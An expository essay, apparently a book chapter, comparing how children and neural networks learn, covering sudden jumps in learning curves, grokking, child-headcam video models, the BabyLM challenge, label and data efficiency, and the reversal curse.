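Many children seem to start learning words much faster in their second year. In 2007, Bob McMurray showed that this acceleration can happen without children suddenly realising that everything has a name or acquiring a new ability, two explanations that psychologists have suggested.

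In his simulation, a child learns many words in parallel at a constant rate, and knows a word after hearing it often enough. Words differ in difficulty, with few easy ones and many of moderate difficulty. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 words, and that the time needed to learn them follows a bell curve with an average of 60 months and a standard deviation of 18. The child's vocabulary then grows like this:

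| Age in months | Words known | Words gained in the previous six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | – |
| 18 | 98 | 60 |
| 24 | 228 | 130 |
| 30 | 478 | 250 |
| 36 | 912 | 434 |

The child gains over seven times as many words in the last six months as in the first six, without becoming any better at learning. The child learns the few easy words first, and then more and more words of moderate difficulty reach the threshold at about the same time. If there were equally many words at each level of difficulty, vocabulary would grow at a constant rate.

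McMurray's simulation shows that a spurt is not evidence of a new ability, but it doesn't rule out that a new ability plays a part. Knowing some words can help a child learn others, as it did with the red and chromium trays, and this would add to the acceleration. A true spurt may be less common than textbooks suggest. Ganger and Brent (2004) followed 38 children and found that only five had a clear transition from slow to fast word learning, while the others accelerated more smoothly.

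### How small steps produce a jump in a network

A network trained by gradient descent changes its weights a little at a time, but its output can still change abruptly. The two-connection network from the discussion of schemas, in which each connection's growth depends on the strength of the other, shows why. When both strengths start at 0.01, training goes as follows:

| Repetitions | Output |
|---|---|
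| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.93 |

An observer would see almost no change during the first 30 repetitions, even though each connection grows by about 10% per repetition and the learning rule stays the same. Growth of 10% adds only 0.001 to a strength of 0.01, which is too little to notice, but it is obvious once the strength reaches 0.4. If both connections start at 0.5, the long flat stretch disappears.

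Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) worked out the mathematics for deep linear networks, which have several layers but only add and multiply their inputs by weights. For each independent distinction in the training data, the output strength u changes at a rate proportional to

u × (s − u),

where s is how strongly the distinction shows in the data. Growth is slow when u is close to 0, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again near the end. Strong distinctions also grow sooner. In the example above, the output passes half its final value after 48 repetitions. With a correct output of 0.5 instead of 1, this would take nearly 90. A network that has to learn both will therefore improve in two separate stages.

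In a later paper, the same researchers trained such a network on facts about animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally to tell individual kinds apart. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with periods of rapid change between them.

A more dramatic delay is called "grokking". Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. One network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but was almost always wrong on new ones. It took close to a million steps of training to get nearly all the new ones right too.

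Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a similar network to find out what had happened in the meantime. The network first memorised its training examples, then slowly built a general method that represented numbers as rotations and combined them using trigonometry. Its answers to new examples hardly improved during this time because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay favoured the general method, which needed smaller weights, and eventually removed most of the memorised part. Accuracy on new examples jumped only after that. The researchers could follow the network's progress long before the jump by measuring how much it relied on the rotations.

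Researchers have since found ways to shorten the delay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network that has memorised its examples can keep reducing its measured error by becoming more confident, without changing any of its answers. Networks generalised much sooner with a training method that prevents this, so the delay was partly a side effect of the usual training method.

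Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* Small transformers often went through a long plateau without visible improvement, during which they solved part of the problem and tended to repeat the same output. Meanwhile, they were slowly learning which parts of the input to attend to. Gopalani and Hu could change how long the plateau lasted by intervening directly on this attention. They also found the repetition early in the training of larger language models.

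The choice of score can also produce a jump. If a model has to get ten symbols right in a row, raising its accuracy on each symbol from 80% to 90% to 99% raises the share of completely correct answers from 11% to 35% to 90%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that scores like this explained many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. But they can't explain grokking, because the networks that showed it gave a single answer to each problem and had long been perfect on their training examples.

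### People and networks that switch strategy

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, compared 99 people with 99 very small networks on the same kind of task. People saw a cloud of moving dots, pressed one of two keys, and got feedback after every answer. At first only the direction of movement determined the correct key, and on the hardest trials the movement was so faint that people scored about 60%. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct key, but people weren't told about the change.

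Only some people noticed the colour. The researchers measured how steeply each person's accuracy rose on the hardest trials and compared it with the steepest rise among 20 people for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people switched abruptly, after an average delay of 130 trials. Of these, 39 later said they had used colour. Another 18 people said the same but had not improved abruptly enough to count, so noticing a rule doesn't always produce a sudden improvement.

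The networks had one input for movement and one for colour, and multiplied each input by a weight and a "gate". Gradient descent adjusted both, but a penalty pulled each gate towards zero. The researchers also added random noise to every adjustment. Of the 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly, after an average of 175 trials.

The penalty explains why only some networks switched. When a gate is almost closed, training opens it only if

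input × weight × error > 0.07,

where 0.07 is the strength of the penalty. The colour input was about 0.22. In networks that later switched, the colour weight averaged 1.2 when colour became useful, and in the others it averaged 0.4. If the error is 0.5, the left side is 0.13 for the first kind of network, so the gate begins to open. For the second kind it is 0.04, and the gate stays shut until noise happens to push the weight above about 0.64. Once a gate starts to open, the weight and the gate strengthen each other, as in the two-connection network.

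Löwe and colleagues tested this by giving new networks the larger weights in advance, which raised the share that switched from 46% to 71%. Without noise, no network switched. With a different penalty, which weakens as the gate closes, networks also improved abruptly, but their delays varied less and all of them switched.

The researchers call the hidden colour weights "silent knowledge", which is misleading for the early weights. Colour had no connection with the correct answer until the task changed, so there was nothing to know about it, and noise had given some networks large colour weights by chance. Hidden learning began only after colour became useful. The networks with large weights then started adjusting their colour gates within a few trials, well before their answers changed.

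The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers could make anywhere from none to all of the networks switch, depending on how far they raised the noise. They also chose the strength of the penalty arbitrarily, and the larger networks they tried, with 48 hidden units, switched only 18% of the time. The study shows that a sudden, delayed and unpredictable improvement needs no special mechanism for insight, but not that people's brains work like these networks.

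In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to nap after practising the dot task. About 86% of those who reached N2, a fairly light stage of sleep, later discovered the colour rule, compared with 64% of those who only dozed and 56% of those who stayed awake. People weren't randomly assigned to a stage of sleep, so those who reached N2 may have differed in other ways. But if sleep helps, something relevant to the solution changes before the person is aware of it.

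Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) scanned people's brains while they tried to recognise objects in hard-to-read black-and-white pictures. When a solution came with a stronger feeling of insight, activity patterns in the visual cortex changed more from before the solution to after it, and people were more likely to remember the solution later. But comparing activity before and after a solution can't establish how long the change had been building up.

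### Sudden learning can be slow

Swapping the answers, as Bower and Trabasso did, is a better test of hidden progress than the shape of the learning curve. If someone reverses the correct output of the two-connection network after 40 repetitions, when its output is still only 0.17, the network has to undo its hidden progress and needs about 35 repetitions just to return to its starting strengths. Swapping the answers did not set the students back. Their jump and the network's could look the same on a graph, even though only the network had been gradually learning the answer beforehand.

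The students could jump because they already knew what colour and shape were, and the experimenter had described the possible features. They had to choose one of five, with feedback on every card. This fits the idea that earlier experience makes fast learning possible, but it isn't evidence that the experience was unlabelled. A jump also doesn't show that the learner had useful earlier experience, since the two-connection network starts with almost nothing and also jumps.

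A sudden improvement is also weak evidence of how many examples a learner needs. The network that learned clock arithmetic improved as suddenly as any student, but only after nearly a million training steps. A child who gets a little better at recognising zebras with each of five pictures is learning gradually, from very few examples.

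## How little data and how few labels do networks need?

To test directly what a network could learn from a child's experience, researchers have trained networks on recordings from small cameras fixed to children's heads.

### Learning to see from a child's camera

Most networks that learn without labels do much worse on these recordings than on photographs like those in ImageNet. The video shakes and blurs, objects block one another, and children spend much of their time in the same few rooms. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) describe a network that does far better on such recordings. They call it a world model because it predicts how a scene will change, and "zero-shot" because it can then do tasks without having seen examples of them.

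The network trains on pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the patches from the second, and predicts the rest. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. About 100 patches are too few to show what everything looks like, so the network has to get that from the first frame. The patches mainly help it infer how the objects and the camera have moved.

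After training, the weights stay fixed. The researchers get answers from the network by making a small change to its input and comparing its predictions with and without the change:

- To measure motion, they mark a spot in the first frame and look for where the mark appears in the predicted second frame.
- To judge depth, they use the views from two cameras side by side as the two frames. Near things shift more between the views than distant things do, so the method for measuring motion also shows which of two points is nearer.
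- To find an object, they move one patch of it, such as part of a cup's handle. If the network predicts that certain other pixels will move too, those pixels probably belong to the same object.

The main version of the network learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children aged five months to five years, or about three months of one child's waking life. It tracked points in real videos about as well as programs trained on labelled motion, but slightly worse in computer-generated videos. More than 90% of the time, it could tell which of two points was further away. It separated objects about as well as some programs trained on photographs in which people had outlined the objects by hand, but not as well as SAM2, which used far more human annotation.

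The researchers also had the network predict the result of short scenes in which a hand moved objects. It was right nearly every time in almost all the categories they tested. V-JEPA2, another network that learns from video without labels, did about as well after its usual training on a much larger and more varied collection, but not after training on the children's videos.

A stricter test used only 132 hours from one child, recorded when the child was 9 to 30 months old. That is about 13 days of waking life, yet the network did nearly as well on most tasks. It also did about as well when it went through the recordings once, in the order they were made, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day.

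A network trained by gradient descent can learn a lot about motion, depth and objects without labels, from less visual experience than a toddler has had. This is good evidence that a child could learn these things in the same way. But the network's performance also depended on how the researchers trained it and how they got answers from it. When they replaced their own method of getting answers with a standard one that matches similar features, the same network performed only about as well as other label-free networks. It also did much worse when they hid equal shares of both frames during training.

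The method of getting answers therefore matters as much as the training. The researchers wrote this method by hand, and they suggest that evolution may have given babies brain circuits that do the same job. Babies would then be able to see objects without labels, but they would need some inherited instructions for using what they had learnt.

The tests also leave out much of what a young child knows. The network doesn't learn what anything is called, and because it is given only two frames, it can't be tested on whether it predicts that a hidden object still exists. Its predictions become blurred when a scene could continue in several ways. In the test with the hand, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, which is a fairly lenient standard.

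### Learning words from one child's recordings

In 2024, Vong and colleagues tried to teach a network words from one child's recordings. They used 61 hours of video from when the child was 6 to 25 months old, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The recordings provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults talking to the child.

The part of the network that processed images first learned from the child's video without labels. The whole network then learned to give similar representations to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and different representations to frames and words from different times. No labels identified which object a word referred to, or whether the object was in view.

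In the test, the network was given one of 22 words and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the child's own video. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained with the frames and utterances shuffled did little better than chance. The original network could also apply some words to clean photographs of objects it had never seen, but it was right only 34.7% of the time in that test, which covered 64 words.

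This shows that a network can connect some words with objects using a small part of one child's experience. It does not show fast learning, because the network went over the recordings many times and still made many mistakes. The researchers also estimated that one label was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. A simple classifier that used the same visual features but learned from labelled frames scored 81.6%.

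The scores from the two projects aren't comparable, because one tested perception and the other tested words. Together, though, they suggest that a network with a child's experience has more difficulty learning which things share a name than learning to see. Aw and colleagues leave that problem to future work, which they hope will combine their network with the speech children hear.

### A hundred million words

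Researchers study the same question for text through the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. At Frank's upper estimate of a million words a month, a child hears 100 million by about age eight. Nearly a third of the text the organisers supplied in 2025 is speech to children. The rest includes children's stories, conversations, film subtitles and the simplified version of Wikipedia. Under the 2026 rules, a model may go over its training data at most ten times.

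*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 contest. The table shows average scores on the tests of language ability. For comparison, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, and GPT-2, an ordinary language model from 2019. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

| Training text | Best 2025 entry | Best GPT-BERT | GPT-2 |
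|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 49.1 |

GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so on these tests a better design more than made up for having a tenth of the text. But in 2025 no contestant beat the previous year's winner with 100 million words, and with 10 million the improvement was only one point.

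Models did best on grammar. BLiMP, the main grammar test, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The dogs bark", than to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The dogs barks". Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, they did worse than both Llama and people. One award-winning paper found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

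The models were also poor at in-context learning. The organisers had hoped to replace some fine-tuning with examples in the input, but found that the models had too little training data for this to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than a contestant's model sees in ten passes over 100 million words.

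The most successful entries changed what the model learned to predict or how the network worked. The best entry trained on 10 million words, for example, concentrated on hidden words that the model predicted poorly. Ordering the training text, such as from easy to hard, was the most popular approach but not among the most effective. Adding pictures did not help, though the organisers suspect this was partly because they supplied the pictures already processed. Feedback from a larger model helped somewhat but was less effective than ordinary training on text. Among models trained on text alone, those that used more computation did not reliably do better.

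Results from the 2026 contest also suggest that the design of the network matters. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, gave their network separate channels for what words mean and how they relate to one another. Their best model was sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word category when they wrote. In their experiments with 10 million words, this change improved grammar more than a new training objective did, but enlarging the channel for relations did not help further. People score about 89% on the English BLiMP test. The best score contestants had posted by 6 May, early in the contest, was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word category, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

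Networks don't seem to learn consistently better from text that resembles what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites research in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of the contest's text with models trained on the same amount of text from an encyclopedia. The models trained on the contest's text scored 7 to 8 points higher on grammar but 17 to 22 points lower on keeping track of which objects are where.

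In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) improved on the baseline by 11 points and led the multilingual category at the time of their entry. Part of the improvement came from using a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. This satisfies the limit of 100 million words, but the model that rewrote the text had trained on far more. Children get similar help when their parents simplify their speech, so the method isn't unrealistic, but the result is weak evidence of what a network can learn from 100 million words alone.

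BabyLM models show that a network can learn most of the grammar on these tests from about as many words as a child hears. They fall much further short of children in using language. They have no bodies and nobody to talk to, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the way they learn.

### How few labels are enough?

The best-known test of how few labels a network needs uses the ImageNet photographs but hides 99% of their labels, leaving about 13 labelled pictures in each of the 1,000 categories. In 2020, Ting Chen and colleagues at Google used a method called SimCLR to train a network on all the photographs without using labels, then fine-tuned it with the remaining labels. It named 48.3% of new pictures correctly, compared with 25.4% for a network of the same size trained only on the labelled pictures. A version four times as wide reached 63.0% with the same labels.

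By 2022, a group at Amazon had raised the score with 1% of the labels to 80%. Their network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the photographs, then trained on the labelled photographs, and finally trained on its own guesses for the rest, as in self-training. It scored about the same as Inception-v4, a strong network from 2016 trained on all 1.28 million labels.

Meta's DINOv3, a later label-free model released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion pictures. With its weights frozen and a single layer added to name the categories, it reaches 88.4% on ImageNet. That layer trained on all the labels, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 80%, but it shows that a network can now learn without labels nearly everything it needs to recognise objects. Using fewer labels takes more computation and more pictures. SimCLR went over ImageNet's photographs up to 1,000 times, and DINOv3 used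 more than 1,000 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains.

Unlabelled training can help without such huge collections. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, used only 10,000 unlabelled pictures and a much simpler first stage. Each layer of their network applied fixed filters that detect edges, then kept only the combinations of filter responses that varied most from picture to picture and passed them to the next layer. This requires no gradient descent, because each layer's weights can be calculated directly from the responses it receives.

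The researchers then trained the network on labelled pictures and compared it with one that had started from random weights. They tried 10 to 100 categories, with 10 to 100 labelled pictures in each. The network with the unlabelled first stage did better in every case, and its advantage was greatest with few categories and few labels. It also needed fewer training examples to reach the same accuracy, even counting the unlabelled ones.

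They then froze nearly half the layers after the first stage, so that labels could affect only the later ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly, but it dropped a lot when they froze the same layers with random weights. The early layers had evidently learnt most of what they needed without labels.

This is the clearest support in machines for the second claim about context-building, that unlabelled experience makes labels more useful, because the two networks had the same design and labelled training. But the benefit shrank as labels were added. When the networks were used to predict people's brain activity, the unlabelled stage gave a clear advantage with 1,000 labelled pictures and made no difference with 10,000. The edge filters were also built in, so the network did not have to learn everything from its 10,000 pictures.

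None of these networks learned a category from one label in a test with 1,000 options. The network that distinguished coatis from numbats after one example of each had an easier task because it chose between only two categories. Thirteen labels per category is still close to what a child might need for an unfamiliar kind of animal, and about a hundredth of the number ImageNet provided.

### Learning what actions do

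A label can also record what someone did, such as which keys a person pressed while playing a video game. A video of the screen doesn't show the key presses. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how many of these labels a network needs to learn the effects of actions. Their program Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to predict video of the game *Minecraft*, in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build tools.

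The researchers had about 2,500 hours of video of people playing a computer game, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. They trained one version of the network on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. They then tested how well it predicted what the screen would show after a given series of actions. On one measure of picture quality it scored 85% as high as a version trained with all the actions, and on another it scored just as high. With only 10 hours of actions, the scores were 53% and 75% as high.

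The network had therefore learnt most of what it needed from unlabelled video, including how blocks look from different angles and what happens when one breaks. The 100 hours mainly taught it which keys cause which changes, much as the two-curve learner needed labels only for the names. Even when the researchers supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world, the network could predict much of what those actions would do in two other worlds that look very different.

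A child has an advantage here, because the brain knows what command it sent to the arm, so no one needs to record the action. But a baby watching other people is in the same position as the network with unlabelled video, and may need only a little practice to connect what it has seen with its own movements.

The experiment measured how well the network predicted the game, not how well it played. To train the program to play, the researchers used all the recorded actions. The program then practised only within its own predictions of the game, and became the first to obtain diamonds from recorded play alone. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 key presses and mouse movements, and the program succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. An earlier OpenAI program used about 100 times as much video.

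### Exchanging computation for data

If a network has a fixed amount of data, its designers can often get more out of it by using more computation. The simplest way is to train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this helps. If a model trains on U tokens and then repeats them R times, they found that the result is about as good as training once on

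D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

tokens of fresh text. After four passes, which means three repeats, D′ is 3.7 times U, so repeated text is almost as good as new text. After 40 passes it is only 15 times U, though the computation has grown 40-fold. However often the model repeats the text, D′ can't exceed 16.4 times U. On this formula, the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates for a person could never be worth more than about 3.3 billion, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

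In practice, too much repetition can make a network worse. Kim and colleagues found that a network with 300 million parameters, trained in the standard way, eventually got worse as it kept training on the same 200 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but left out most of those runs when they fitted their formula.

Kim and colleagues used stronger weight decay to prevent such memorisation, and this reduced the text needed by a factor of 2.29. Combining it with averaging the predictions of many networks raised the factor to the 5.17 mentioned earlier, but both figures assume unlimited computation. The best set of networks the team actually trained, five with 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less text than the standard method.

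This used a great deal of computation. Each of the five networks was 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens and, by the researchers' rule for such sets, went over the text about 16 times. Training all five therefore took roughly

140 × 16 × 5 ≈ 11,000

times as much computation as one compute-optimal network that sees the text once. The extra cost over the standard method in their comparison is smaller, because that method also used large networks and repeated the text.

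The researchers could at least avoid most of the computation needed to run several networks after training. They had eight networks of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a single network of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The single network kept 83% of the improvement. A network also improved when it learned from text that another network of the same size and design had generated, even though neither had seen any new data.

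Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, take this idea further by generating text that does more than imitate the original. They first find pairs of similar documents in the training data, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They then train a language model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, this model writes new documents based on the existing ones, and another model trains on both the real and the generated text.

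In one experiment, researchers trained three models on 200 billion tokens each. The first trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times, and averaged 47.7% on a set of question-answering tests. The second trained on the same text repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion tokens of synthetic text, and averaged 50.0%. The third trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition and averaged 53.2%. The synthetic text therefore provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

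In a larger experiment, with 50 billion tokens of real text and a trillion tokens of training, it provided just under half of the benefit. But the gap was smaller to begin with. The best-supplied model scored just 1.7 points higher than the model that repeated its text, and it had only 482 billion tokens of distinct text, less than ten times as much as the others.

The three models used the same amount of computation for training, but that figure excludes the computation needed to write the invented text. A language model needs about a third as much arithmetic to write a token as to train on one, so writing 75 billion tokens adds roughly 12.5% to the computation for training on 200 billion. The writing also requires a trained language model, and if none is available, training one could roughly double the total. About 15% of the invented documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger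 one contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones.

The improvement is still relevant to the comparison with people, because the model that wrote the documents had learned only from the original data. That data already contained the relationships between documents, but ordinary training, which treats each document separately, had not captured them. A person who reads about the same event in two newspapers can compare the reports and notice what they have in common. The improvement supports Knoche's point that people may get more out of each experience by thinking about it afterwards.

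Some useful training data contains no human text. Dan Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patterns from cellular automata before training them on ordinary text. Cellular automata are grids of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours. A small network with random weights set the rule for each grid. The rule varied between grids, so the models had to infer it from the earlier patterns to predict the later ones.

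After training on only 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models could reach the same performance with up to 38% less text, and their final performance at predicting text improved by up to 6%. The extra computation was small, because the patterns are easy to compute and 164 million tokens is few by the standards of pre-training. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, which took more computation.

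A grid of changing cells contains no facts about the world and no grammar, so the models presumably gained a more general ability to find a rule in a sequence and apply it. A short program can generate any number of such patterns, which fits the earlier point that a genome could hold useful expectations in little space. However, the saving in data is far smaller than the gap between people and language models.

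The amount of data needed has fallen much further for programs that play games. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, similar to the practice a human tester had, its mean score was 194% of the tester's and its median was 109%. DQN, a program from 2015, had needed about 500 times as much play to do as well.

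EfficientZero made up for its short practice with planning. Before each move, it simulated 50 steps in its learned model, or 5 million simulated steps for 100,000 real moves. It also replanned earlier moves using what it had since learned. Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors for each game. That is a modest amount of computing, but it comes to about 28 processor-hours for two hours of play, and Byrnes would also want to count the simulated steps.

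The average also hides some failures. In *Private Eye*, where the player is a detective searching a city for clues and stolen goods, the tester scored nearly 70,000 points and EfficientZero about 100. Points are rare in this game, and a program can plan a route to a reward only if its model predicts that the reward is there. Agent57 did better than people on games like this, but it had billions of frames of practice in which to find rewards.

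Dreamer 4 avoided this problem in *Minecraft*, where diamonds are just as hard to find by chance, by learning from recordings of people who had already found some. More computation can help a program learn more from its experience, but it can't help the program discover a reward if that experience contains no evidence of it.

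## Do trained networks learn new things as quickly as people?

Adults bring decades of experience to a new task, so the fairest comparison is with a network that has already had long training, using a task that is new to both. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) made this comparison in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*. They invented three families of 3D objects and had people and pre-trained image classifiers learn to tell them apart.

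### Three families of invented objects

A computer program grew the objects by imitating the way embryos develop and species evolve. Each family descended from one parent shape, so its members looked alike, but no single feature defined the family. In each of six rounds, people saw the same 36 training pictures, 12 from each family. They guessed the family each time and learned whether they were right. They then sorted 51 new pictures without feedback. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.3 seconds.

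Six networks, three older designs and three newer ones, went through the same rounds. All of them had already trained on ImageNet, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on the 36 pictures. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Learner | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Older networks | 92% | 75% |
| Newer networks | 96% | 83% |

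Huber and colleagues measured data efficiency as how much accuracy on new pictures improved per training picture. The networks were about as efficient as people by this measure.

Averaged over the rounds in which learning took place, people scored 0.2 percentage points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, while the networks scored between 5 and 26 points lower. The researchers conclude that networks first learn details of the training pictures and only later something that applies to new ones, while people learn what is general from the start. But people's small gap could also mean that they are bad at memorising 36 briefly flashed pictures. The older networks did as well as people on new pictures, and their gap came from doing better on the training pictures.

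The comparison is small. The researchers' conference abstract, *Contrasting learning dynamics* (2024), reports about 6,300 human trials, which fits 12 people doing 522 trials each, but the main analysis covers only seven of them. The researchers left out one person who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement, which raised the human average. They also used each network's best round, because several got worse at new pictures towards the end, and this helped the networks.

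The experiment also doesn't test learning from a single example, since everyone had seen 12 labelled pictures of each family before the first test. Huber and colleagues cite a more extensive 2023 study by Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, in which adults learned to distinguish pairs of new objects. Networks whose visual stage stayed fixed did worse than people after one or a few examples. So a pre-trained network can match people given a few dozen labels, but people may still do better with only the first few.

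### Plato taught Aristotle

A language model often needs only one example to learn something in context, but keeps it only while the example is in its input. What it learns from fine-tuning lasts longer, but it can often use a new fact only in the form it was trained on. A model fine-tuned on sentences like "X is Y's son" may be unable to answer "Who is Y's son?" Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. The same models can easily answer the question when the original sentence is in their input.

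Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a more general weakness in latent learning. In a model, latent learning means picking up information that doesn't matter for the current task but could be useful for a later one. The title comes from experiments on rats that learned a maze before it contained any food.

They make this more precise by dividing a training example into an experience x, a task t and the correct answer f(x, t). Suppose x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and t is "Who did Plato teach?" The same sentence also answers another question, t′: "Who taught Aristotle?" The model has learned from other examples how to answer questions like t′. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on x with t will still not generally enable the model to answer t′ once x is no longer in the input. They predict the following results:

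| Question | Is "Plato taught Aristotle" in the input? | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

The second row shows that the weights contain the fact, and the third shows that the model can reverse it. Only the fourth requires latent learning. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce errors on the training data, and in this example, learning to get from "Aristotle" back to "Plato" would not reduce those errors.

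The researchers tested the prediction on transformers that they trained from scratch on invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". The training data contained 20,000 of these facts and the reverse of 19,800 of them, such as "fep are meeker than dax". Although the training data included so many examples of reversal, the models' accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero.

A second test used 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The model saw the full key to every code and practised encoding messages, but the practice messages for some codes left out certain symbols. Afterwards the model could reproduce the whole key. It could also encode the unpractised symbols if the key was in its input, but without the key it failed almost completely.

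Associations can sometimes make up for this. If a model has learned that most birds have wings, it may correctly answer that eagles do, even though no training sentence said so. In a test with many such associations, the ordinary model inferred missing facts fairly well, but did worse when the researchers made the wrong answers equally plausible. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that associations also explain some earlier successes. In one, a language model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told to answer as Latent's AI, it sometimes used German.

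### Finding objects that were never the goal

The maze test is close to the original experiments on rats. Each maze had small rooms joined by doors, with 20 objects scattered among them, and the program could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. During training it had to find 15 of the objects. It often passed the other five on the way, but they were never its goal in that maze.

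One version of the program learned from rewards in 3,072 mazes, and another learned by imitating the best routes in 100 smaller mazes. Both also had to reproduce what they had seen, so they could not reduce their error by ignoring the five unused objects. When the researchers later asked for one of these objects, both versions did much worse than with the other 15. Some of their successes probably came from wandering until the object appeared.

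Lampinen and colleagues then added several earlier documents or journeys to the input before each question or maze, including at least one that contained the information the model needed. This removed nearly all of the failures on the reversals and codes. It also helped considerably in the mazes, but the program was still far less successful with the five unused objects than with the other 15. This may be because reaching a new object takes a long series of correct moves, whereas a single sentence can supply a missing name.

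The benefit depended on having the right memory, since adding irrelevant documents made almost no difference. The models also needed practice using what was in their input. Some training documents for the reversal test stated a fact and its reverse together, and without them, a model with the right memory in its input answered only about 12% of the missing reversals.

These results show what a good memory could contribute, but the researchers chose which experiences to retrieve, which is the hard part of remembering. In the imitation mazes, they supplied only relevant journeys that started near the program's current position. A person looking for a shop they once walked past has to find the right memory among thousands, and often can't. Developers could avoid this search by having a model work out the implications of its training data in advance and training it on those, but someone would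 have to guess which implications will matter.

### People and models learn the same ranking

The reversal experiments had no human participants, and people can also have trouble recalling an association backwards. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and language models the same invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess. Learners judged eight statements about neighbours in the ranking as true or false, such as that Lincoln was better than Einstein, and found out the correct answer after each response. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

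The 72 people went through the statements 20 times. The researchers fine-tuned three open language models from 2024, with about 70 billion parameters each, on the same statements. They also tested the models in context, with the earlier statements and answers in the input. Models learning in context passed 90% accuracy within two repetitions, while people took ten on average and fine-tuned models took 35.

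All the learners then judged 40 statements, which covered every pair in both orders. In half of the rankings Einstein was above Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other half he was below. People scored 90% on the first kind and 86% on the second. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%, although they had learned the original eight statements perfectly. The models' accuracy fell to chance when the names in those eight statements changed places.

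The models learned the statements fastest in context, and in-context learning also gave better results than fine-tuning. But the models were still worse than people at working out what followed from the statements. They had particular trouble with pairs of names two or three places apart in the ranking when Presley was above Einstein.

Of the 54 people in the final analysis, 29 said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, before the test, and 37 said they had done so during the test. People who used a ranking in the test scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the ranking as a single line of text, it also answered almost perfectly, though it had not made such a summary for itself.

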